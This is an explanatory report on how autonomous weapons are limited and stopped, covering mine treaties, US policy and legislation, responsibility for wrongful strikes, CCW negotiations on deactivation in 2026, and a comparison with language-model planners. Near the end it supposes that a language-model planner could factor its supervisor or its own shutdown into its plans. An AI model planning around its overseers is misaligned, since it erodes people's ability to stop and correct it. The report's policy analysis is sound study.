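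The hour for an unanchored mine starts when its user loses control of it, much as a drone's expiring permission starts to run out when the drone loses its link. An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed deadline, but those who lay it must do their "utmost" to make it harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching it, they must announce the danger zone once military needs permit. The convention has large gaps. Its wording covers only mines that explode on contact, which excludes magnetic and acoustic mines, and it formally applies only when every country in the war has joined it.

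Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, allows at most 10 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the back-up mechanism, at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

These figures imply a standard for the back-up. A mine stays live only if both mechanisms fail, so

share still live = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those in which the back-up also fails

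With the first share at its limit of 10 percent, the back-up may fail in at most 0.001 ÷ 0.10 = 1 percent of those mines. If only 5 percent failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in 2 percent. (This treats a mine that misses its 30-day deadline as one that will never destroy itself.)

If the two failures are independent, the back-up fails as often in mines whose main mechanism has failed as in the others, so engineers can test the mechanisms separately. By the rule of three, about 30 trials without a failure support the 10 percent limit and about 300 support the 1 percent limit. Testing the combined limit directly would take about 3,000 mines, with none still working after 120 days.

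Testing the self-destruct mechanism and its back-up separately can mislead if their failures are related. If 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct and 100 have a faulty back-up, about 10 will have both faults, provided the faults are independent. But if damp gets into some casings and ruins both mechanisms, perhaps 50 mines will have both, which is five times the limit of 10. A shared part can also reduce the danger. If one battery powers the self-destruct timer and the fuze, a flat battery prevents self-destruction but also leaves the mine unable to detonate normally.

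Under the protocol, timers and human guards can partly substitute for each other. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines without timers by hand, but generally only inside a marked area that troops monitor and fence to keep civilians out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for its members, even if the mines have timers. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention.

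None of these treaties covers loitering munitions, and none requires that a person be able to stop a mine by command. They support the view that automatic limits can partly substitute for an abort. They also show that states can agree on a failure rate, which Article 57 does not set.

### What American policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, although soldiers, officials and journalists often imply that it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

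| Question | Answer under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Must a weapon stop by itself? | Yes, if it can't finish within its limits and gets no further operator input |
| Must an operator be able to stop it in flight? | Not in every case. The definition of a supervised autonomous weapon includes this ability |
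| Does it cover early laboratory research? | No |

Misreading Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons can keep an army from building something it is allowed to build. In 2021, a colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise every engagement. CSIS points out that the directive allowed the autonomy he thought it forbade, and exempted it from the senior review.

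Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that the American standard means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system's functions when necessary. This goes further than the directive's text. The best support for their reading is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive adopts. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the principle applies to AI, so a radar-homing weapon with ordinary programmed rules might not be covered. A weapon that nobody could stop after launch could therefore pass the American review, at least in theory.

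The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. An American commander who can stop a plainly unlawful attack therefore can't ignore the duty to do so just because the directive doesn't spell it out.

### The June order and the Senate's provisions

The White House order of 5 June 2026, which directed the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, is mainly about speed. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires the AI these agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Aborting an attack would count as corrective action, but so might grounding the weapon the day after, so the definition doesn't settle whether anyone must be able to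 stop an attack in progress.

The order is stricter about preventing outsiders from stopping a system, requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A manufacturer could not keep its own off switch, so if it discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to persuade the government to act. The order followed a dispute in February and March with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

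The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability". The order's paragraph on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

The deadline for a new directive was 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published one by early December, and it has long said little publicly about how it applies the existing version (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). CSIS wants the new directive to treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

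The Senate's defence committee put its own rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit the rules to Senator Mark Kelly, but the Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one that Kelly co-wrote. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

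The draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the senior review. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Its technical requirements go beyond the directive in several places:

- People must be able to supervise the system and receive adequate data about what it is doing.
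- The system must include methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Kelly's draft provision would stop the Pentagon from dropping the directive's standard in a rewrite. A commander can meet that standard by deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon, and the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the provision would effectively override the president's order by preventing the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Their claim is too strong if it means that a person must approve each strike.

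The requirement for a method of termination could have more practical effect. Read strictly, it would bar the American military from using a weapon like the Harpy, while Article 57 leaves open whether an attack must be capable of being called off. The Pentagon might argue that a timer is a method of termination, but that would be difficult to reconcile with the separate requirements for supervision and manual control.

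In December it was still uncertain how much of this would become law. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers published versions that day, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

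The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomous weapons for use against small drones, autonomy for uncrewed boats, and the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website. No section heading in the parts on procurement and research mentions human judgment or responsibility, so the Senate's provisions, if they were kept, are probably in a later part. This version of the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

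The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, without waiting for Congress. Vincent reports that, according to an internal memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress passes no legislation.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Suppose a loitering munition destroys a civilian bus. Several people and organisations could be responsible, each for something different.

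| Who | What they may have to answer for | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Launching against orders, or failing to abort when able to | The operator could not see the problem or had no time |
| Commander | Choosing the weapon, area and time, and accepting the risk of mistakes | Prosecutors must prove what the commander knew |
| State | Violations of the law of war by its armed forces | Victims can rarely sue, and an honest mistake may not be a violation |
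| Maker | Defects, or false claims about what the weapon can do | Courts often shield military suppliers |

Criminal responsibility is the hardest kind to establish because serious war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, an attack that causes excessive civilian harm is a crime only if the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive. After the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. American military law also punishes negligence, such as dereliction of duty, though mostly with lighter penalties.

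Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. That rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a machine can't commit a crime. But a prosecutor doesn't need the rule if the commander's own decision to launch was unlawful.

A state can be responsible for a violation it did not intend. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Victims still have trouble getting compensation. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because US law bars claims against the government arising from combat, and the court extended that protection to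 the companies. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody could predict or control it well enough to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for what the machine did if they couldn't foresee it, and senseless to punish the machine. He also argued that nobody should fight with a weapon if no one can be held responsible for the crimes it causes. Human Rights Watch thinks the 2023 directive fails to address serious concerns, including accountability.

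The American government replies that existing law already covers these weapons, and that people remain accountable because they choose the mission parameters, supervise where necessary and review the design. This argument works fairly well for a mission-specific weapon. In the worked example with the original box, the commander expected two wrong engagements and launched anyway. That case leaves no gap in accountability, because the commander had the relevant numbers and made a bad decision. If the tests had missed a weakness in smoke, investigators would have to ask who tested the weapon and who sent it into smoke.

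An argument from ordinary negligence law also supports the reply. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Somebody who deploys a system known to behave unpredictably can't use that unpredictability as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for compensation and discipline, but it doesn't establish the knowledge that a war crime requires.

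Some of the gap is therefore real, but the same gap exists without autonomous weapons. People chose the target of the 2021 Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody for it. Autonomy can make the problem worse by spreading decisions among more people, each of whom might make only a small mistake. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a 2026 strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that an AI-assisted targeting system had used outdated information from when the site was part of a military compound. "People failed to update a database", Baker wrote, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

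Formal approval can also put the blame on someone who had little chance to prevent the mistake. Mako and Al-Thani cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender software recommended. An operator in that position formally approves the strike, but the commanders who set the pace and accepted a reported error rate of 10 percent had much more influence over how many people died by mistake.

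Assigning each duty to a named person before deployment would close part of the gap. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every AI system, including autonomous weapons, to one or more legally responsible people or organisations, and lets them revoke its authority. The register would help investigators find the right person, but they would still need to show what that person did wrong, using records of what the weapon sensed, which limits it had and who could have stopped it. A loitering munition usually destroys its own records on impact, so it would have to transmit them first, which jamming may prevent.

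## What have states agreed about control and deactivation?

States have agreed that people need to exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed to a binding rule that requires them to be able to switch one off. They reached this agreement under the CCW, the UN convention whose protocols already regulate mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

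From 2024 to 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days of formal meetings writing "elements of an instrument". The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In March ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, already expected them to miss that deadline.

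### The clause in December 2025

The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Four of them bear on how people limit and stop a weapon:

- People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically.
- The weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
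- Its users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- It operates only inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon could satisfy the first measure without anyone being able to stop it by command. A loitering munition that destroys itself after nine hours would satisfy it, even if nobody could contact the munition. A gun with an off switch would also satisfy it, but a simple landmine would not.

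The draft contained no figures, unlike the CCW's mine protocol. It did not define "timely" or specify how reliable a self-destruct mechanism must be. Ten minutes might be timely enough for a weapon circling over empty sea, but would be far too long for one that has begun to attack a bus carrying passengers.

The rule on mission parameters would stop a weapon from enlarging its own search area or adding a new kind of target. This is useful because expanding the search to an area with no new targets can only add wrong engagements. The word "significantly" allowed harmless changes, but the draft didn't specify who would decide which were harmless.

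The text used "should" for all of these measures. A separate paragraph used "must", but only to require that states take the measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. A government could take a measure into account and then decide against it.

### The last session

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two draft reports, circulated on 7 July and 3 September, and extra suggestions from the chair.

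On 1 September the July draft still contained most of the December measures, though it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, Bonnie Docherty listed the measures in the draft's paragraph on control: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, an assurance that only a human can change the mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. She urged states to adopt that text or a stronger one.

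The chair's extra suggestions then loosened parts of the list. The best record of the argument that followed is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript that is accurate enough to show speakers' positions but not their exact words. The chair had removed the reference to the number of engagements, apparently because the broader phrase "scale of the operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase covered the point, but argued that limiting the number of engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep it within its commander's intent.

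The chair's text allowed a change to mission parameters only if a human made or authorised it. Israel objected that a system might lawfully update itself within limits that people had set beforehand, and proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Under that wording, the rule would forbid only what the law already forbids. Israel has a point about small updates, but the December draft had dealt with those through the word "significantly".

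### What survived on 4 September

Late on the last day, the group still had not agreed on a report. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called delegates back for 7:30 p.m. The report is dated 4 September, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

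The following week, delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's Review Conference. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. Panama was sorry to lose some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, as well as the ethical considerations.

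France listed four things that the report lacks: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | Last session | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it stops itself | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | Uncertain, but not among the gaps France listed |
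| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Only a human may make or authorise a change | Missing, according to France |
| Types of target, time and area | Users limit all three | Users "can" limit them, in the chair's proposal | Uncertain, but not among the gaps France listed |
| Number of engagements | Users limit it | Absent from the chair's proposal | Uncertain, with no clear sign that it returned |

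The limit on changing mission parameters may have been dropped in the final hours. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, Türkiye stated before the evening break that it read a subparagraph of the control provision as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This suggests that the text still mentioned mission parameters at that point. Some weaker wording may also have survived that France did not think worth counting.

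It is harder to tell from delegations' later statements whether the deactivation clause survived, and in what form. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so, and Italy also described concrete measures, so the list was not removed entirely. France did not mention deactivation in its own list, which weakly suggests that the clause is still there, but France may not have meant that list to be complete.

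Whatever remains on control is probably advice. On the last day, Türkiye listed six paragraphs that use the word "must". The list, which Türkiye said was incomplete, did not include the paragraph on control. Türkiye accepted even those six only as restatements of duties that each state already has. The United States later said the measures can support compliance with IHL, and Panama noted that none of the elements in the report are binding.

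Two of the gaps that France listed concern the danger that a weapon may change after people have approved it. Under the December draft, states would have had to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and to keep the weapon from changing its own mission parameters. The United States confirmed that the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modified systems. This is a serious omission because manufacturers already send software updates to weapons in the field.

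### A definition based on capability

The new definition is in paragraph 25 of the report, which Aurel Sari quotes in an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together", and the whole is "capable of" finding a target, choosing it and attacking it with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

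Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch read out how it should be understood. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. The purpose a weapon was designed for and its main function don't matter; the group had considered proposals based on these and had not adopted them. A weapon that could kill therefore counts even if its users aim it only at empty vehicles.

This differs from the American approach, which classifies weapons by intended use and so lets a drone with two modes, like the Mini Harpy, change category between sorties. Read literally, paragraph 25 covers the Mini Harpy on every sortie, because the drone is capable of attacking by itself whichever mode its crew chooses. That need not be a burden when an operator approves every attack, since this is already about as much control as anyone is asking for. It is harder to tell whether a drone has the capability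 if it would need only a software update to attack by itself.

In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon a category of targets and it picks the individual objects, it is still a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon makes the same distinction, so the Harpy is autonomous under both definitions.

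Sari thinks the definition leaves much unsettled, mostly because of the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which meant that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to function. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same thing and only avoids a term that delegations understood in different ways.

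Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The combination can change with each attack, so it may be impossible to list the parts of the weapon in advance. Sari adds that an ordinary sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it could contribute to such an attack, and might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

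The last step seems a little strained, because the paragraph is about what the whole combination can do, and a radar without a weapon can't engage anything. But the worry about boundaries is sound, and it affects deactivation. A rule that people must be able to deactivate "the system" is clear only if the system's boundary is clear. If one targeting program serves ten launchers and someone switches one off, the program can still assign that launcher's target to another.

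The United States called the definition flexible and clear. Italy liked that it was broad enough to refine later. Türkiye accepted it as a description that does not constrain anyone. The paragraph itself allows future changes.

### Must anyone be able to step in?

Governments at the talks disagreed about what a commander must still be able to do after launch. Hardly any asked for constant human control over a weapon in flight. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC, which all wanted strong wording, said explicitly that they were not asking for it.

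In the chair's version, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would comply with international humanitarian law. Ireland wanted to add that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation.

The two wordings give different results in the earlier example of a Harpy commander who learns in the third hour that ambulances have parked beside a radar. Under the chair's wording, the commander has arguably done enough if the assessment at launch was careful. Ireland's wording calls for a new judgement because the facts have changed, but the commander has no way to act on it.

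Singapore objected that the Irish text seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It added that constant control could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to think and intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the Irish wording requires only that, when the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people can apply the outcome to the weapon at that moment.

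Singapore's air-defence example is a good argument against a duty to approve or veto every shot, but a weak one against a duty to be able to deactivate the system. A crew can't veto each shot against a salvo of missiles, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 show how badly people can judge even when they have about a minute. But an air-defence battery is one of the easiest autonomous weapons to switch off between engagements, because the crew is usually nearby and the automatic mode may run for hours with nothing to shoot at.

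Israel made the more basic objection that IHL requires a lawful result but does not prescribe how people must reach it, so the text should not demand a human determination for each use. Israel said people could exercise judgement before the weapon flies, through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. On the last day, Türkiye similarly stated that the references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase.

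Pakistan disliked the chair's sentence for the opposite reason. If control is acceptable "provided" that people have made a determination, then the determination can replace the control. A commander could assess an attack in good faith and satisfy the paragraph, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, the ability to act. That seems the clearest statement of the problem in the debate, because a careful commander with no radio link still can't stop the weapon.

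The ICRC sought a compromise. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Someone who sends a radar-seeking drone over open sea for 20 minutes may control its effects quite well without a radio, but is less likely to do so if the drone spends nine hours over a port. This approach fits the law better than a demand for a permanent link, though it relies heavily on the commander's predictions.

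The United Kingdom wanted the text to connect judgement to "measures of control". Under its proposal, a person first judges what the law requires, given the expected effects. Armed forces then carry out that judgement through limits on the weapon and on where and how they use it. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human, and the UK replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a wider set of controls. Japan supported the British proposal.

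Delegates also debated word order at length. The chair suggested changing "human judgement and control", the phrase in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control of the system. Pakistan resisted it because attaching "human" only to judgement could be read to mean that the machine controls itself. Norway preferred the old phrase because it kept people central to the use of force, but would accept the new order if the rest of the package was strong enough.

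The new order seems to have replaced the old one, because the United States, Türkiye and In den Bosch all used it when they described the text. Italy's summary indicates that the words "directly or indirectly" also stayed in. Both suit governments that want to exercise most of their control before launch.

### Duties or a menu

The same delegates disagreed about whether the measures should be mandatory. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. It pointed out that they were already very general, with no maximum area or duration, and that some required only that users be able to do something, such as limit the weapon's effects. It argued that making such mild rules optional would leave them almost meaningless. Bangladesh also feared that essential safeguards would become optional.

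Canada did not see the measures as obligations that all apply at once. Israel described them as tools that might help in some circumstances, and said that the United States and South Korea understood them the same way. It proposed introducing the list with "can include, where appropriate".

The chair's wording left open whether the measures were required, and Norway praised it for making them neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred to make them mandatory but was prepared to accept the wording if nobody weakened it further.

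The ICRC's position is the stronger one here, because a binding rule could require some method of deactivation and still let states choose the method. There is a fair argument for leaving them that choice, since a timer that makes sense for a drone could shut down a ship's missile defences in the middle of an attack. The December text had already done so by allowing deactivation either by people or by automatic mechanisms.

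Russia went further than Israel. At the preparatory meeting, it agreed that human control is important for complying with IHL, but insisted that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States also maintained that existing law is sufficient, but was keener to keep working out how that law applies. Pakistan recalled an American proposal under which people would put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon is used. In a brief statement at the preparatory meeting, China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention, and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

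### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Its main question on autonomous weapons was whether to begin negotiating a binding protocol. The ICRC wanted the negotiations held in 2027, and its president had renewed a joint appeal with Guterres in August.

Support had grown during the year. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 states, including 14 NATO members, had declared the draft ready for negotiation. The UK was not among them, although it calls the CCW its preferred forum. By August the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on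 autonomous weapons*.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. A state can support a binding treaty in principle without thinking this draft is ready, and some supporters are not parties to the CCW and have no vote there. The trend still looks real. But under a consensus rule, a few firm opponents can block agreement whether 42 or 98 states are in favour.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. India had not wanted to negotiate at once either. In September it had asked for more time to deliberate and for a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements. By contrast, South Africa, Austria and Switzerland had argued that another round of discussion would not be enough. Panama had suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if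 the group was only going to repeat itself.

The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. The group will keep drafting a regulatory text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site.

The Swiss government was more positive about this result than campaigners were. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the openings of a Swiss foreign ministry statement and a critical report by the broadcaster Swissinfo. The ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward. Swissinfo reported that Stop Killer Robots and other organisations found the outcome disappointing and considered it the lowest common denominator.

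The ministry has some grounds for its view. The old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument. Once governments have argued over a complete text, they also tend to find it harder to claim that the subject is not ready for rules. But a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference, which gave the ministry a reason to present it as a success. In September Switzerland had said its objective was a legally binding instrument, perhaps combined with politically binding parts, and the conference did not commit anyone to that.

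The campaigners' criticism is more convincing on the point that matters most for deactivation, which is that a state opposed to a binding rule can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The group also has to restore measures that were in its own draft a few months ago. The outcome resembles what the United States had asked for in September, a mandate of several years with more meetings and perhaps subgroups for legal and technical questions. More expert time could produce a better clause on deactivation, with a definition of "timely" and a failure rate for self-destruct mechanisms, or it could produce another long list of measures that apply only "where appropriate".

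Governments that lose patience could negotiate outside the CCW. Those that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines did so after the CCW adopted a weaker mine protocol in 1996, and they concluded the Ottawa Convention a year later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. In September, India, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the work on autonomous weapons between forums, and Japan stressed that the CCW includes the major military powers. A treaty from another forum could require that these weapons can be deactivated, but some of the countries that build the most of them would probably not join.

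## How do these weapons compare with general-purpose planning systems?

The drafts that states debated in Geneva would have kept a weapon from changing its own mission parameters. Most mission-specific weapons can't do this, because their software only compares sensor readings with a profile that people have loaded. A general-purpose planning system, by contrast, takes a goal in ordinary language, divides it into smaller tasks, carries them out, checks the results and revises the plan. Developers usually build one on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, and often images, to produce answers, computer code or instructions for other software.

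| Property | Mission-specific weapon | General-purpose planner |
|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | One kind of attack, which people define before launch | Almost any goal that a person can put into words |
| Length of plan | A few fixed steps, which a long flight only repeats | Many steps, adding up to hours of skilled human work |
| Perception | A few target types, through sensors that suit them | Text and ordinary images of almost anything, with odd mistakes |
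| Reaction time | Often a fraction of a second | Seconds to minutes |
| Hardware | A small computer on board | Usually a data centre and a link to it |
| Predictability | The same reading normally gives the same result | The same question can give different answers |
| Changing its own task | Impossible if engineers have frozen the software | A normal part of its work |
| Representing its operator or its own shutdown | At most a record that a stop command has arrived | Possible, because its training text and instructions describe such things |

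The Harpy can fly for nine hours, but in that time it only listens for radar signals, compares them with its target profile and attacks if they match. A general-purpose planner ordered to keep a tank battalion from reaching a bridge could consider blocking the road, jamming the battalion's radios or destroying the bridge, and work out what each would require. It can start from the commander's purpose, which a target profile doesn't include.

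The last row of the table matters most for control. A Harop's software has to register an abort command, but it needs no description of who sent it or what happens to the weapon afterwards. A language model has learned from text that often describes commanders, off switches and people who get around orders. If its instructions mention a supervisor, its plan can take the supervisor into account, whether or not the model understands any of this as a person would.

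### Fast control

Narrow systems are much better at steering something fast. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* a racing drone called Swift, which flew itself using an onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest lap, half a second faster than the best human lap. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a control command, while expert pilots take about 220. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220.

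A language model that reasons at length before each decision would be too slow to control a drone in flight. If it wrote 1,000 words of reasoning at 100 words a second, each decision would take 10 seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 200 metres in that time.

In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former drone racing league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached nearly 96 km/h. The race courses had gates in known places, and nobody was jamming the drones or hiding the gates. Swift, another autonomous racing drone, could fail if the lighting changed, and it wasn't trained to recover from a collision, whereas a human pilot can often keep flying after one.

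Air combat programs have also moved from simulation to real aircraft. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision.

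Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights. In mock dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots on board could switch the software off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights, but did not publish who won. In May and June 2025, an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic in long-range combat exercises, including one against a real fighter. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

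None of these programs had to decide whether a target was lawful. They show that a narrow system can fly an engagement very well once someone has defined it.

Narrow systems also need far less hardware. Swift ran on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese language model that anyone can download, has 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up about 235 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Smaller models fit on a drone but plan less well. A drone that relies on a large model in a data centre would lose its planner whenever it lost its link, whereas a Harpy carries its radar library on board.

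### Plans that would take a person hours

The best measure of how much a planner can do by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length refers to the human's working time, and a model may finish much sooner. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and the 2026 update, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly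 getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this ability is increasingly hard to measure.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

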